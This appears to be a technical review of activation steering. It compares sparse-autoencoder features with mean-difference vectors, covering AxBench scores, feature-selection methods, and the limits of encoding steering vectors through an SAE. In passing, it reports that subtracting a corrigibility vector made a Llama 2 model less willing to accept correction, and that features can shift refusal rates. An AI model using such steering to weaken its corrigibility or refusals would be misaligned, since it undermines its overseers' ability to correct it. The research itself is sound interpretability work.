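# Combining sparse-autoencoder features with supervised steering vectors

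## What gap are the hybrid methods trying to close?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers usually do this by adding a fixed vector to those numbers. The vector can come from labelled examples, meaning texts that show some behavior and texts that do not, or from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled text. Since late 2024, a number of methods have tried to combine the two sources. A benchmark published in January 2025 measured the gap they are trying to close: vectors from labelled examples steered better than SAE directions, and neither came close to asking for the behavior in the prompt.

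### Adding a vector to the activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer a token has an activation, a long vector of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019). Each layer computes an update from the current activation and adds it back in. The activation is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns this sum into probabilities for the next token. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering several values at once, notes that editing the residual stream therefore changes what the model does.

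Steering makes the edit at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. The method adds the same vector at every token the model generates. A larger α strengthens the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave an early and very simple recipe for v in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult. With the vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

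A single pair of prompts is a noisy basis for a vector, since any two prompts differ in many ways. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair held the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behavior and once with the letter that shows its opposite, and they recorded the activation at that letter. The result is the mean-difference vector:

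v = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋

The first term is the average activation over the n₊ examples that show the behavior, and the second is the average over the n₋ examples that do not. The method is called CAA, after the title above, or DiffMean. The two members of a pair differ only in the answer, so the subtraction cancels whatever the question contributes to the activations.

The effect varies a lot with the behavior. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector hardly worked on the same kind of test. Adding it moved the probability of the sycophantic answer slightly the wrong way, from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger strengths also made the model's free-form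 text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues kept to a limited range. Some version of this tradeoff between effect and quality appears in nearly all work on steering.

Making a mean-difference vector takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor. But the vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, intended or not. If the honest answers in a training set are also longer, the vector will represent some length along with honesty. *VIAS* also notes that mean-difference vectors for different values can be similar. When they lie along the same line, reweighting them can't produce a new direction.

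### Sparse autoencoders and feature steering

The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the hypothesis that models store concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, a model has many more concepts than dimensions, and any one activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few concept directions. If this is right, finding a dictionary that rebuilds each activation from a few entries should recover those directions.

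An SAE does this in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix E, which has one row per feature in the dictionary, and adds a bias b. The function σ then sets low values to zero. ReLU, the simplest version, does this to all negative values, while the later JumpReLU does it to values below a threshold that the network learns separately for each feature. The result, z, is a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder matrix D has one column per feature, called the feature's decoder direction. The second equation adds up the decoder directions of the active features, each weighted by its activation, and adds a constant c. The sum, ĥ, is the SAE's approximate reconstruction of h.

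Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the number of active features. (Some SAEs penalize the total size of the feature activations instead.) The penalty makes the dictionary useful. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that a network trained only to reconstruct could do so without separating anything meaningful. Raising λ makes the codes sparser but the reconstruction worse.

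This loss uses no labels. The features get their names afterwards, usually from another language model that reads the passages where a feature is most active and briefly describes them.

These dictionaries can be very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Up to 35 percent of the variance therefore remained in the reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million features. The project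 used over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, but once an SAE is trained, every feature in it is available as a candidate for steering.

The best-known demonstration used a feature that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when researchers amplified this feature, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. Templeton and colleagues used such interventions mainly to test whether a feature affects the model's behavior, since a feature could respond reliably to a concept and still have no effect.

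There are two ways to steer with a feature f. One is to take its decoder direction d as the steering vector and add it, exactly as above: h′ = h + αd. The other, which the literature calls clamping, is to fix the feature's activation at a chosen value α. For this one runs the encoder, replaces the entry z_f by α, decodes, and adds back the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, so that the part of the activation the SAE missed is not lost. Most of the terms cancel, and what is left is

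h′ = h + (α − z_f)d

Clamping a feature also adds a multiple of its decoder direction, d, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is. If the feature is clamped at 10, a token where its activation was 0 receives 10d, a token where it was 3 receives 7d, and a token where it was 12 loses 2d. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that leaving out the autoencoder's error term would mix the effect of changing the feature with the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

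### The AxBench result

By the end of 2024, researchers had reported many successes in steering with both kinds of vector, but mostly on small sets of tasks that did not allow a comparison. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran twelve methods through the same test. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and steered at two layers of each. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, it drew 500 concepts, each a short description such as "layout attributes in a UI design context".

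Each concept had 144 training examples, half positive and half negative. For the positives, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini answered ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. For the negatives, the Gemma model answered other instructions normally. The mean-difference vector is the average activation over the tokens of the positives minus the average over the tokens of the negatives. Panickssery and colleagues used the same formula, but their examples were much more closely matched. Here the two halves differ in their author and instructions as well as in the concept, so the vector presumably also carries some of gpt-4o-mini's style.

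At test time, the steered model answered ten instructions per concept, each at fourteen steering strengths. The best strength for each concept was chosen on five of the instructions, and the score came from the other five. The task is odd because the concept usually has nothing to do with the instruction. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reproduces a training item that asks for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, with the concept "terms related to online gambling and casinos". A good answer has to list the houses, use gambling or casino terms, and still read well.

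A judge, again gpt-4o-mini, gave every answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2: for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

In one published output, the instruction was to explain natural selection, and the concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. Under SAE steering, the model wrote that "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the enthusiasm of the participants. The judge gave 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these scores is 3 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2, a little below the ordinary average of 1.33. Another method, with its steering set too weak, produced a sensible explanation without the concept and received 0, 2 and 1. The ordinary average of those scores is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0 because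 the term 1/concept in its denominator grows without limit as the concept score approaches zero.

An answer can therefore have only five overall scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since the lowest nonzero score is 1, an average of 0.165 means that at least 83 percent of the answers scored zero.

These are the average scores that Wu and colleagues report for the methods that matter most here:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
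|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, which preceded the user's request. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one vector per concept on the labelled examples. The SAE row shows results for adding the decoder direction; clamping scored worse, averaging 0.088.

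The mean-difference vector beats the SAE feature at every site, by 0.12 or 0.13 at the earlier layer of each model and by 0.03 or less at the later layer. Concept by concept, with ties counted as half, it wins only 58.7 percent of the comparisons.

Labels also don't guarantee good steering. Three of the methods that Wu and colleagues tested used labels but still scored below the SAE. A linear probe, the direction that a classifier learns for telling positives from negatives, averaged 0.098. A vector trained directly to make the positive answers more likely averaged 0.026. SAE-A, a variant of the SAE method that uses the labels to pick the feature, averaged 0.157.

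### Two gaps

The gap between the SAE feature and the mean-difference vector is 0.074. The gap between the mean-difference vector and prompting is 0.655, nearly nine times as large. "Closing the gap" can therefore mean two things. A hybrid method might bring dictionary features up to the level of a labelled vector, which would be progress for dictionary methods but would still leave a method that fails on most answers. Or it might bring steering of any kind up to the level of prompting, which is what matters to someone who only wants the behavior. A method that improves on plain SAE steering by half only roughly matches the mean-difference vector.

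Beyond AxBench, evidence for the gap between features and labelled vectors comes from CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. In the results that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss in their survey, the mean difference scored 84.5 when computed on ordinary activations and 42.3 when computed on SAE features. As they rightly note, the whole difference cannot be attributed to the SAE, because the two settings used different layers.

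The gap to prompting now looks less permanent than it did in early 2025. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes activation steering that imitates the changes a prompt makes inside the model. It outscored prompting at layer 20 of each model, two of the four AxBench sites. It gained because the concept was more strongly present in the answers, but on the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reran the 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B with its own protocol and found that a learned shift of the activations scored 0.867, against 0.914 for LoRA. Its answers were shorter and its instructions different, so these scores can't be compared with the table above, but the two methods finished close together within that experiment. Adding something to the activations is evidently not a weak intervention in itself, and its effect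 depends a great deal on what is added.

### What the concept labels do to the comparison

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features and describes most of them with labels generated automatically by gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-4o-mini. In one respect this favors the SAE, because every concept in the test has a feature labeled as representing it, while a concept that a user thought up might not.

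The benchmark's use of automatic labels counts heavily against the SAE. An automatic label is a guess based on the text that activates a feature, and it may not match what the feature does to the model's output. Take a feature labelled "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", one of the descriptions in the benchmark. If the feature really responds to the word "root" anywhere, or if turning it up makes the model write about something else, the judge will compare the output with the label and give a zero. The mean-difference vector avoids this problem because its positive examples are texts that gpt-4o-mini wrote to fit the label, so it points toward the concept the judge scores even when the label is wrong about the feature. The SAE's score of 0.165 therefore measures its features and their labels together. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAE's poor showing at least partly to the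 limits of automatic labelling, which tends to produce shallow descriptions tied to single tokens.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the feature labels to test how much of the gap comes from labeling. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts, to look for Gemma-2-9B features whose activity matched a tag such as "baseball". On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA baseline. A hundred random features with their original Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as in AxBench, so a more generous testing procedure does not explain the improvement.

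The rebuttal is partial, as Jørgensen and Hansen say. Their procedure keeps only the fifty best matches between feature and tag and screens features for their influence on the output, so it shows what good features with good labels can do, not what to expect of a feature for a given concept. Feature selection seems to matter a lot even without new labels. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a nearly threefold gain on AxBench from selecting features by their effect on the output. Prompting also improved in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment, probably because the simpler labels were easier for the model to follow, and it still outperformed the features. Some of the low scores in AxBench therefore reflect concepts that are hard for any method.

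Better labels narrow the gap between the two kinds of vector but don't make them interchangeable. A mean-difference vector captures the target along with anything else that differed between the two sets of examples. An SAE decoder direction may be purer, but nothing in the SAE's training ties it to the intended behavior. The hybrid methods use labels to make that connection. Some use them to choose which features to steer with. Others use them to build the steering vector itself, and use the dictionary to clean the vector, provide its coordinates or define what it should activate. Still others include them in the dictionary's training.

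## Is the gap only a matter of choosing the right features?

The simplest way to use labels is to leave the dictionary unchanged and use labelled examples to choose the single feature that represents a concept. The steering vector is still that feature's decoder direction. If SAE features did badly on AxBench because the benchmark paired concepts with the wrong features, choosing them this way should recover most of the lost performance.

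Wu and colleagues included such a method, SAE-A, in the benchmark. For each concept, SAE-A runs the SAE over the labelled training texts and records every feature's highest activation in each text. It then keeps the feature with the highest AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the feature's highest activation is greater in a random positive text than in a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

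AxBench also tests how well each method detects concepts in text. Features chosen by their automatic labels averaged an AUROC of 0.695, and the features that SAE-A picked averaged 0.917. The chance of ranking a text without the concept above one with it therefore fell from about 30 percent to about 8 percent. Many of the automatically labeled features were poor detectors of the concept in their own description, and SAE-A's selection fixed this. But the average steering score did not improve, going from 0.165 to 0.157. On Gemma-2-9B, the score went from 0.191 to 0.186 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.143 at layer 31.

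Other statistical rankings have the same weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features most strongly associated with a behavior were not the best to steer with.

### Detecting a concept and causing it

AUROC measures only a feature's encoder, which determines when the feature is active. The decoder direction's effect on the generated text depends on how later layers respond to it, and running more labelled text through the encoder doesn't measure that response.

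In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov score each half of a feature separately. Both scores use a list of the twenty vocabulary tokens that the feature most directly promotes. They get this list by multiplying the decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. A score near 1 means that the feature responds to the same tokens it promotes.

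For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the activation of the strongest feature. Of the twenty listed tokens, they take the one that now ranks highest in the model's predictions. If its rank is r and its probability is p, they compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. The vocabulary is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that the model now gives to one of the feature's own words. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature and no labelled text.

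A feature's input and output scores can differ widely. One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it at moderate strengths had no clear effect on the text, and at a high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. Amplifying such a feature is a bit like adding its word to the prompt, because the later layers predict what usually follows that word. Another feature, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes the word "hair", and at a suitable strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

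Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were mostly high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to produce words that commonly appear with their top token. For instance, a feature whose top token is "contact" filled the text with "lenses". If features generally follow this pattern, choosing one by how well it detects a concept could easily yield a feature that has little effect on the output.

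In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found slightly higher scores for SAE steering at the earlier layer of each model, whereas the layer pattern would predict higher scores at the later one. So the split between input and output features is a good explanation for SAE-A's failure, but probably not the only one. A text about gambling also activates features for money, games and websites, and any of these might separate the positive texts from the negative ones about as well as a gambling feature does. The positive texts also came from a different model than the negative ones, so a feature that responds to gpt-4o-mini's style could score well too.

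### How much does filtering by output score gain?

Arad and colleagues then tested their output score on the AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-9B. They dropped features whose output score fell below a threshold and averaged the steering scores of the rest. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
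| SAE feature, no filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The nearly threefold gain comes from comparing the best filtered scores with those of Wu and colleagues. But at layer 31 the score had already risen from 0.140 to 0.387 before filtering, and filtering raised it only another 21 percent. At layer 20 the filter did more, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546.

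The rest of the increase comes from a different set-up. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of gpt-4o-mini and drew their own instructions. They also averaged each of the three scores over the answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean for each answer and then average over answers. Suppose one answer scores 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Wu and colleagues' method gives both answers 0, so the average is 0. Arad and colleagues' method gives averages of 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises the score most when some answers miss the concept and others miss the instruction, which tends to happen with SAE steering. The claim that filtered features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 therefore compares numbers from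 two different scales.

Filtering also removes concepts from the average, because AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature. It doesn't make any feature steer better. Someone who needed all 500 concepts at layer 20, and had only these features, would still get an average of 0.293.

The output score does carry information. In a separate experiment, Arad and colleagues counted how often the steered text contained a feature's twenty listed tokens. Raising the output-score threshold roughly doubled the count, while dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test favors the output score somewhat, since both measures use the same twenty tokens. The score takes little compute and is useful for weeding out inert features when there are several candidates for a concept, but it doesn't help when all the candidates are inert.

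### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

People often choose features, and dictionaries, by how easy they are to interpret. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether this is a good way to choose them for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five architectures and six levels of sparsity.

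Wang and colleagues scored every SAE on interpretability and steering. For interpretability, a language model read passages with a feature's active tokens marked, wrote a short description of the feature, and then predicted which of fourteen new passages would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 100 features. As they explain in an appendix, ten of the fourteen passages are random, so a model that always answered "none" would usually score about 0.71. For steering, they ran the AxBench procedure, also on 100 features.

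They then compared the SAEs in pairs to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. It did in about 65 percent of the 4,005 pairs, which gives a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. This measure is 1 if the more interpretable SAE steers better in every pair, −1 if it steers worse in every pair, and 0 if it steers better in half of them, as expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token. There was no clear relation among those with 520 or more active features.

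Wang and colleagues then selected features by Δ Token Confidence, a measure they introduced. They amplified each feature after a neutral opening and recorded how much the log-probability of the model's top next token changed. They kept features that caused a large change in either direction. This measures how strongly a feature affects the output but not what content it promotes. Selecting features this way still raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Selection by output score reached 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255, respectively.

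The abstract reports an advantage of 52.52 percent over the output score, which matches the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Dividing one method's score by the other's gives an advantage of 13 to 41 percent, depending on the model. Some of the gain over no selection must be luck, because Wang and colleagues tried subsets of several sizes for each SAE, some with only a handful of features, and kept whichever steered best, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

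After feature selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one dictionary steer better than the others. But it is evidence against trying to close the gap by training more interpretable SAEs.

### Finding features with Stack Exchange tags

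The experiments so far suggest that features should be selected by their effect on the output, and that detection accuracy matters little. However, Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline selects features mainly by when they are active, and these features steer well.

They took tagged posts and their comments from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects from cooking to law. They ran these texts through Gemma-2-9B and took feature activations at layers 17 and 32 from Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 features. These were the sparsest SAEs available at that size, with ten or eleven features active on a typical token.

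Each feature then serves as a simple classifier. It predicts the tag if its activation frequency, the fraction of a post's tokens on which it is active at all, exceeds a threshold. The pipeline tries thresholds from 5 to 95 percent and keeps the best one for each feature-tag pair.

To compare pairs, Jørgensen and Hansen needed a score that does not depend on how common a tag is. The usual F1 score is

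F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP counts the false alarms, and FN counts the tagged posts it misses. With a rare tag there are far more untagged posts in which to raise a false alarm, so a feature of the same quality gets a lower F1. The calibrated F1 corrects for this by multiplying FP by

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the tag's actual share of posts, and π₀ is a reference share, set to 0.001 for all tags, as if each tag appeared on one post in a thousand.

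This setting makes the score penalize false alarms heavily. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so that w is about 10. One feature finds 60 of them with 20 false alarms, and another finds 40 with one false alarm. The first has the higher ordinary F1 (0.67 against 0.57), but the second has the higher calibrated F1 (0.53 against 0.33). Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that the heavy penalty helps because people leave out tags for topics they mention only in passing. A post about applying for a PhD may refer to Europe without having the tag "Europe". Penalizing false alarms favors a high threshold, which only posts that discuss the topic at length will reach.

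The pipeline then drops tags that occur on fewer than 50 posts, since the score is noisy for rare tags, and features with an output score below 0.001. It keeps the 50 remaining pairs with the highest calibrated F1.

Finally, Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature. They clamped the feature at twenty values from 100 to 575 and had the model answer the same twenty instructions at each. They repeatedly split the instructions, choosing the strength on one part and scoring it on the other. Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept in AxBench, but based each choice on fewer answers. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless present tuning each feature as a departure from AxBench.

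Some tuning of steering strength is hard to avoid. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, took 100 features of Gemma-2-2B that respond to harmful requests and affect the output. They looked for the smallest strength at which each feature raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Twelve features never did so within the tested range, and the other 88 needed strengths between 2 and 10. Features whose decoder directions lie close to many others tended to need less strength. This relation was strongest in Gemma-2-9B, with a rank correlation of −0.55, but in general it only helped to rank the features and hardly predicted the strength itself.

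### What the pipeline achieved

On several forums, the selected features roughly matched AxBench's LoRA baseline but did not match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the settings by hand on seven of the forums and only on layer 32, so layer 17 and the other four forums provide a partial check for overfitting.

The remaining gap to prompting comes from lower ratings for instruction-following and fluency. Feature steering came close to prompting on the concept rating, so the model usually wrote about the tag. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature labelled "China" and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. It received 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. An "alcohol" feature did less harm. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then added a warning to drink responsibly,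 and the response received 1.5.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tested the pipeline without its output-score filter, and the results fell only modestly. This fits the table above, where a threshold of 0.001 gave a small gain and the large gain at layer 20 came at 0.1. Using less sparse SAEs also made little difference. In another test, they kept the selected features but restored their original Neuronpedia labels. These features still steered better than random ones, even when the output score had not been used to select them. The pipeline therefore finds both better labels and features that steer better regardless of their labels.

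Selection by activity works here but failed for SAE-A, possibly because the two methods measure activity differently. SAE-A takes a feature's highest activation in a text, so a feature can score well by responding to a single telling word. The pipeline requires a feature to be active on more than one token in twenty, which is a lot in a dictionary where about ten of 131,000 features are active at a time. A feature that stays active through much of a post is more likely to track the post's subject than a particular word. It may also be better suited to clamping, which holds a feature at a constant value on every token. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a simple test would be to run SAE-A with activation frequency in place of the maximum.

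The pipeline did not always work. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the public Llama Scope SAEs. The model can't be the whole reason, since Khan and colleagues used a different SAE on the same model and found that all 300 of their selected features could raise the refusal rate by ten points. Raising the refusal rate is easier, though, than producing a fluent, relevant answer about a given topic.

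### Starting from the concept or from the dictionary

A larger reason for the difference between SAE-A and the pipeline may be how the concepts are chosen. AxBench fixes the concepts first, and each method has to produce a vector for every one, however badly it fits the dictionary. The pipeline starts from the dictionary and keeps only its best matches. If "baseball" has a clean feature and "contract law" does not, the pipeline evaluates only baseball. The pipeline's scores therefore don't measure how often a user with a particular concept in mind would find a good feature for it.

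The comparison with LoRA has a related weakness. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on their tags, so "on par with LoRA" means on par with its score from AxBench, a harder test with more awkward concepts. The simpler tags helped prompting and might well have helped LoRA too. They cannot explain all of the features' improvement, though, because on the concept rating the features rose along with prompting and also closed some of the gap to it.

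A fairer experiment would fix the list of tags before anyone looked at the dictionary, count a tag without a usable feature as a failure, and give every method the same labelled posts. It would also include the obvious competitor, the mean-difference vector. Jørgensen and Hansen left this baseline out, although they already had the posts and activations needed to compute it. Their results therefore cannot show whether labels are more useful for choosing a feature than for computing a steering vector directly.

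## Why not run a steering vector through the autoencoder?

An obvious way to combine the two sources is to compute a mean-difference vector from labelled examples and pass it through the SAE's encoder. The vector has as many dimensions as an activation, so the encoder can process it and return a list of features. One could then inspect these features, delete those unrelated to the behavior, and decode the rest into a cleaner steering vector. This would be useful for corrigibility, for instance, because the training questions are all about changing how a language model behaves, so the vector may well contain something about software too.

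The list of features is misleading for two reasons. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) found that a mean-difference vector is unlike the activations in the SAE's training data, and that it has negative components, which the SAE can't represent.

### The encoder's bias swamps the vector

Mayne and colleagues computed a corrigibility vector from 290 pairs of multiple-choice answers at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the layer where it steered best. They encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE that has 16,384 features, about 173 of them active on a typical token. As a check, they also encoded a vector of zeros. The table lists every feature that was among the five most active for either vector:

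| Feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |

The encoder computes σ(Eh + b), so the activations for a vector of zeros, which contains no features, come entirely from the bias b. The steering vector v is far shorter than ordinary activations at that layer, so Ev is small and the bias dominates here too. The vector contributes only 5.98 of feature 4888's activation of 95.04.

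Features 4888 and 15603 also came first and second for each of six other behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. The encoding does contain some information about the steering vector. Feature 12695 ranks third for corrigibility but isn't in the top five for a vector of zeros, so at least 11.9 of its activation of 22.64 must come from the steering vector. But anyone reading the top of the list would mistake 4888 and 15603 for the main components of corrigibility.

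Lengthening the vector to the size of a typical activation before encoding it doesn't solve the problem. Activations have some components that are there whatever the text says. On random text they are strongly negative along feature 4888, and the SAE has learned a large positive bias that cancels this and keeps the feature near zero. Both the positive and the negative examples have this component, so the subtraction removes it from the mean-difference vector, and the bias has nothing left to cancel. If one multiplies the vector by s, the encoder computes

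5.98s + 89.06

for feature 4888, which only grows as s increases. An ordinary activation would contribute about −89 in place of the first term. (Mayne and colleagues give the bias as 86.20. It should equal the 89.06 in the table, and they don't explain the difference.)

### Negative components show up as false positives

Even without the bias, the encoder could return only zero or positive values. This suits a single activation, in which a feature is either present or absent. But a difference between two activations has a negative component for every feature that is more active on the negative examples. Mayne and colleagues encoded the positive and negative prompts separately and found that 51.2 percent of the features active on either were more active on the negative ones. About half is unsurprising, since swapping the labels would reverse every sign. Among the 100 features with the largest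 average difference for each of the seven behaviors, between 44 and 58 had a negative difference.

The encoder leaves these components out, and it can also activate features that aren't present. Feature 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the vector has a negative component along it. Feature 3517 is rarely active on either set of prompts. But the two features point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.82), so moving away from 14004 largely means moving toward 3517. The encoder therefore returns zero for feature 14004 and a positive activation for feature 3517.

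A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose that the dictionary has two features with directions

A = (1, 0) and B = (−0.8, 0.6)

Their cosine similarity is −0.8. The encoder takes the inner product with each direction and sets negative results to zero, with no bias. The negative examples contain A at strength 5, so their average activation is (5, 0). The positive examples contain neither feature and average (0, 0). The mean-difference vector is then v = (−5, 0), and its correct description is −5 of A and none of B. The encoder computes

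- for A: 1 × (−5) + 0 × 0 = −5, which becomes 0
- for B: −0.8 × (−5) + 0.6 × 0 = 4

The autoencoder assigns B a strength of 4, although no example contained B. Decoding gives 4B = (−3.2, 2.4), which has about a third less movement away from A than v does, and a vertical component that v lacks.

Still, B is correct in some contexts. Adding v to the activation (5, 0) gives (0, 0), which turns A off. Adding it to (0, 0) gives (−5, 0), for which the encoder outputs B at strength 4. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a steering vector's meaning may depend in this way on the activations it is added to. They didn't test this, but if they are right, no single list of coefficients can describe a steering vector in every context.

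### Better ways to find the coefficients

One repair is to keep the dictionary and throw away the encoder. The task is then to find a few decoder directions whose weighted sum comes close to v, a standard problem called sparse approximation. Lewis Smith described one algorithm for it, gradient pursuit, in *Progress update #1 from the GDM mech interp team* (2024), a Google DeepMind report that also contains steering experiments by Conmy and Nanda. The algorithm starts with all coefficients z at zero and repeats four steps:

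1. Compute the residual r = v − Dz, the part of the vector still unexplained.
2. Take the inner product of every decoder direction with r, and select the feature with the largest one.
3. Let g hold these inner products for all features selected so far, and zeros elsewhere. Replace z by z + ηg, where η = (Dg · r) / (Dg · Dg) is the step size that shrinks the residual most.
4. Set any negative coefficients to zero.

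After k rounds, at most k features have nonzero coefficients. The algorithm uses no bias, so a vector of zeros gets coefficients of zero, which removes the first problem. The second problem remains because of step 4. In the example above, the inner products with v are −5 for A and 4 for B, so the algorithm selects B and gives it a coefficient of 4. It then stops making progress, because the remainder has a negative inner product with A and a zero inner product with B. The result is just as wrong as the encoder's. Selecting by absolute value and leaving out step 4 would give the right answer here, a coefficient of −5 for A. But in a real dictionary with many nearly opposite features, several signed combinations may fit about equally well. Mayne and colleagues consider this the more fundamental difficulty.

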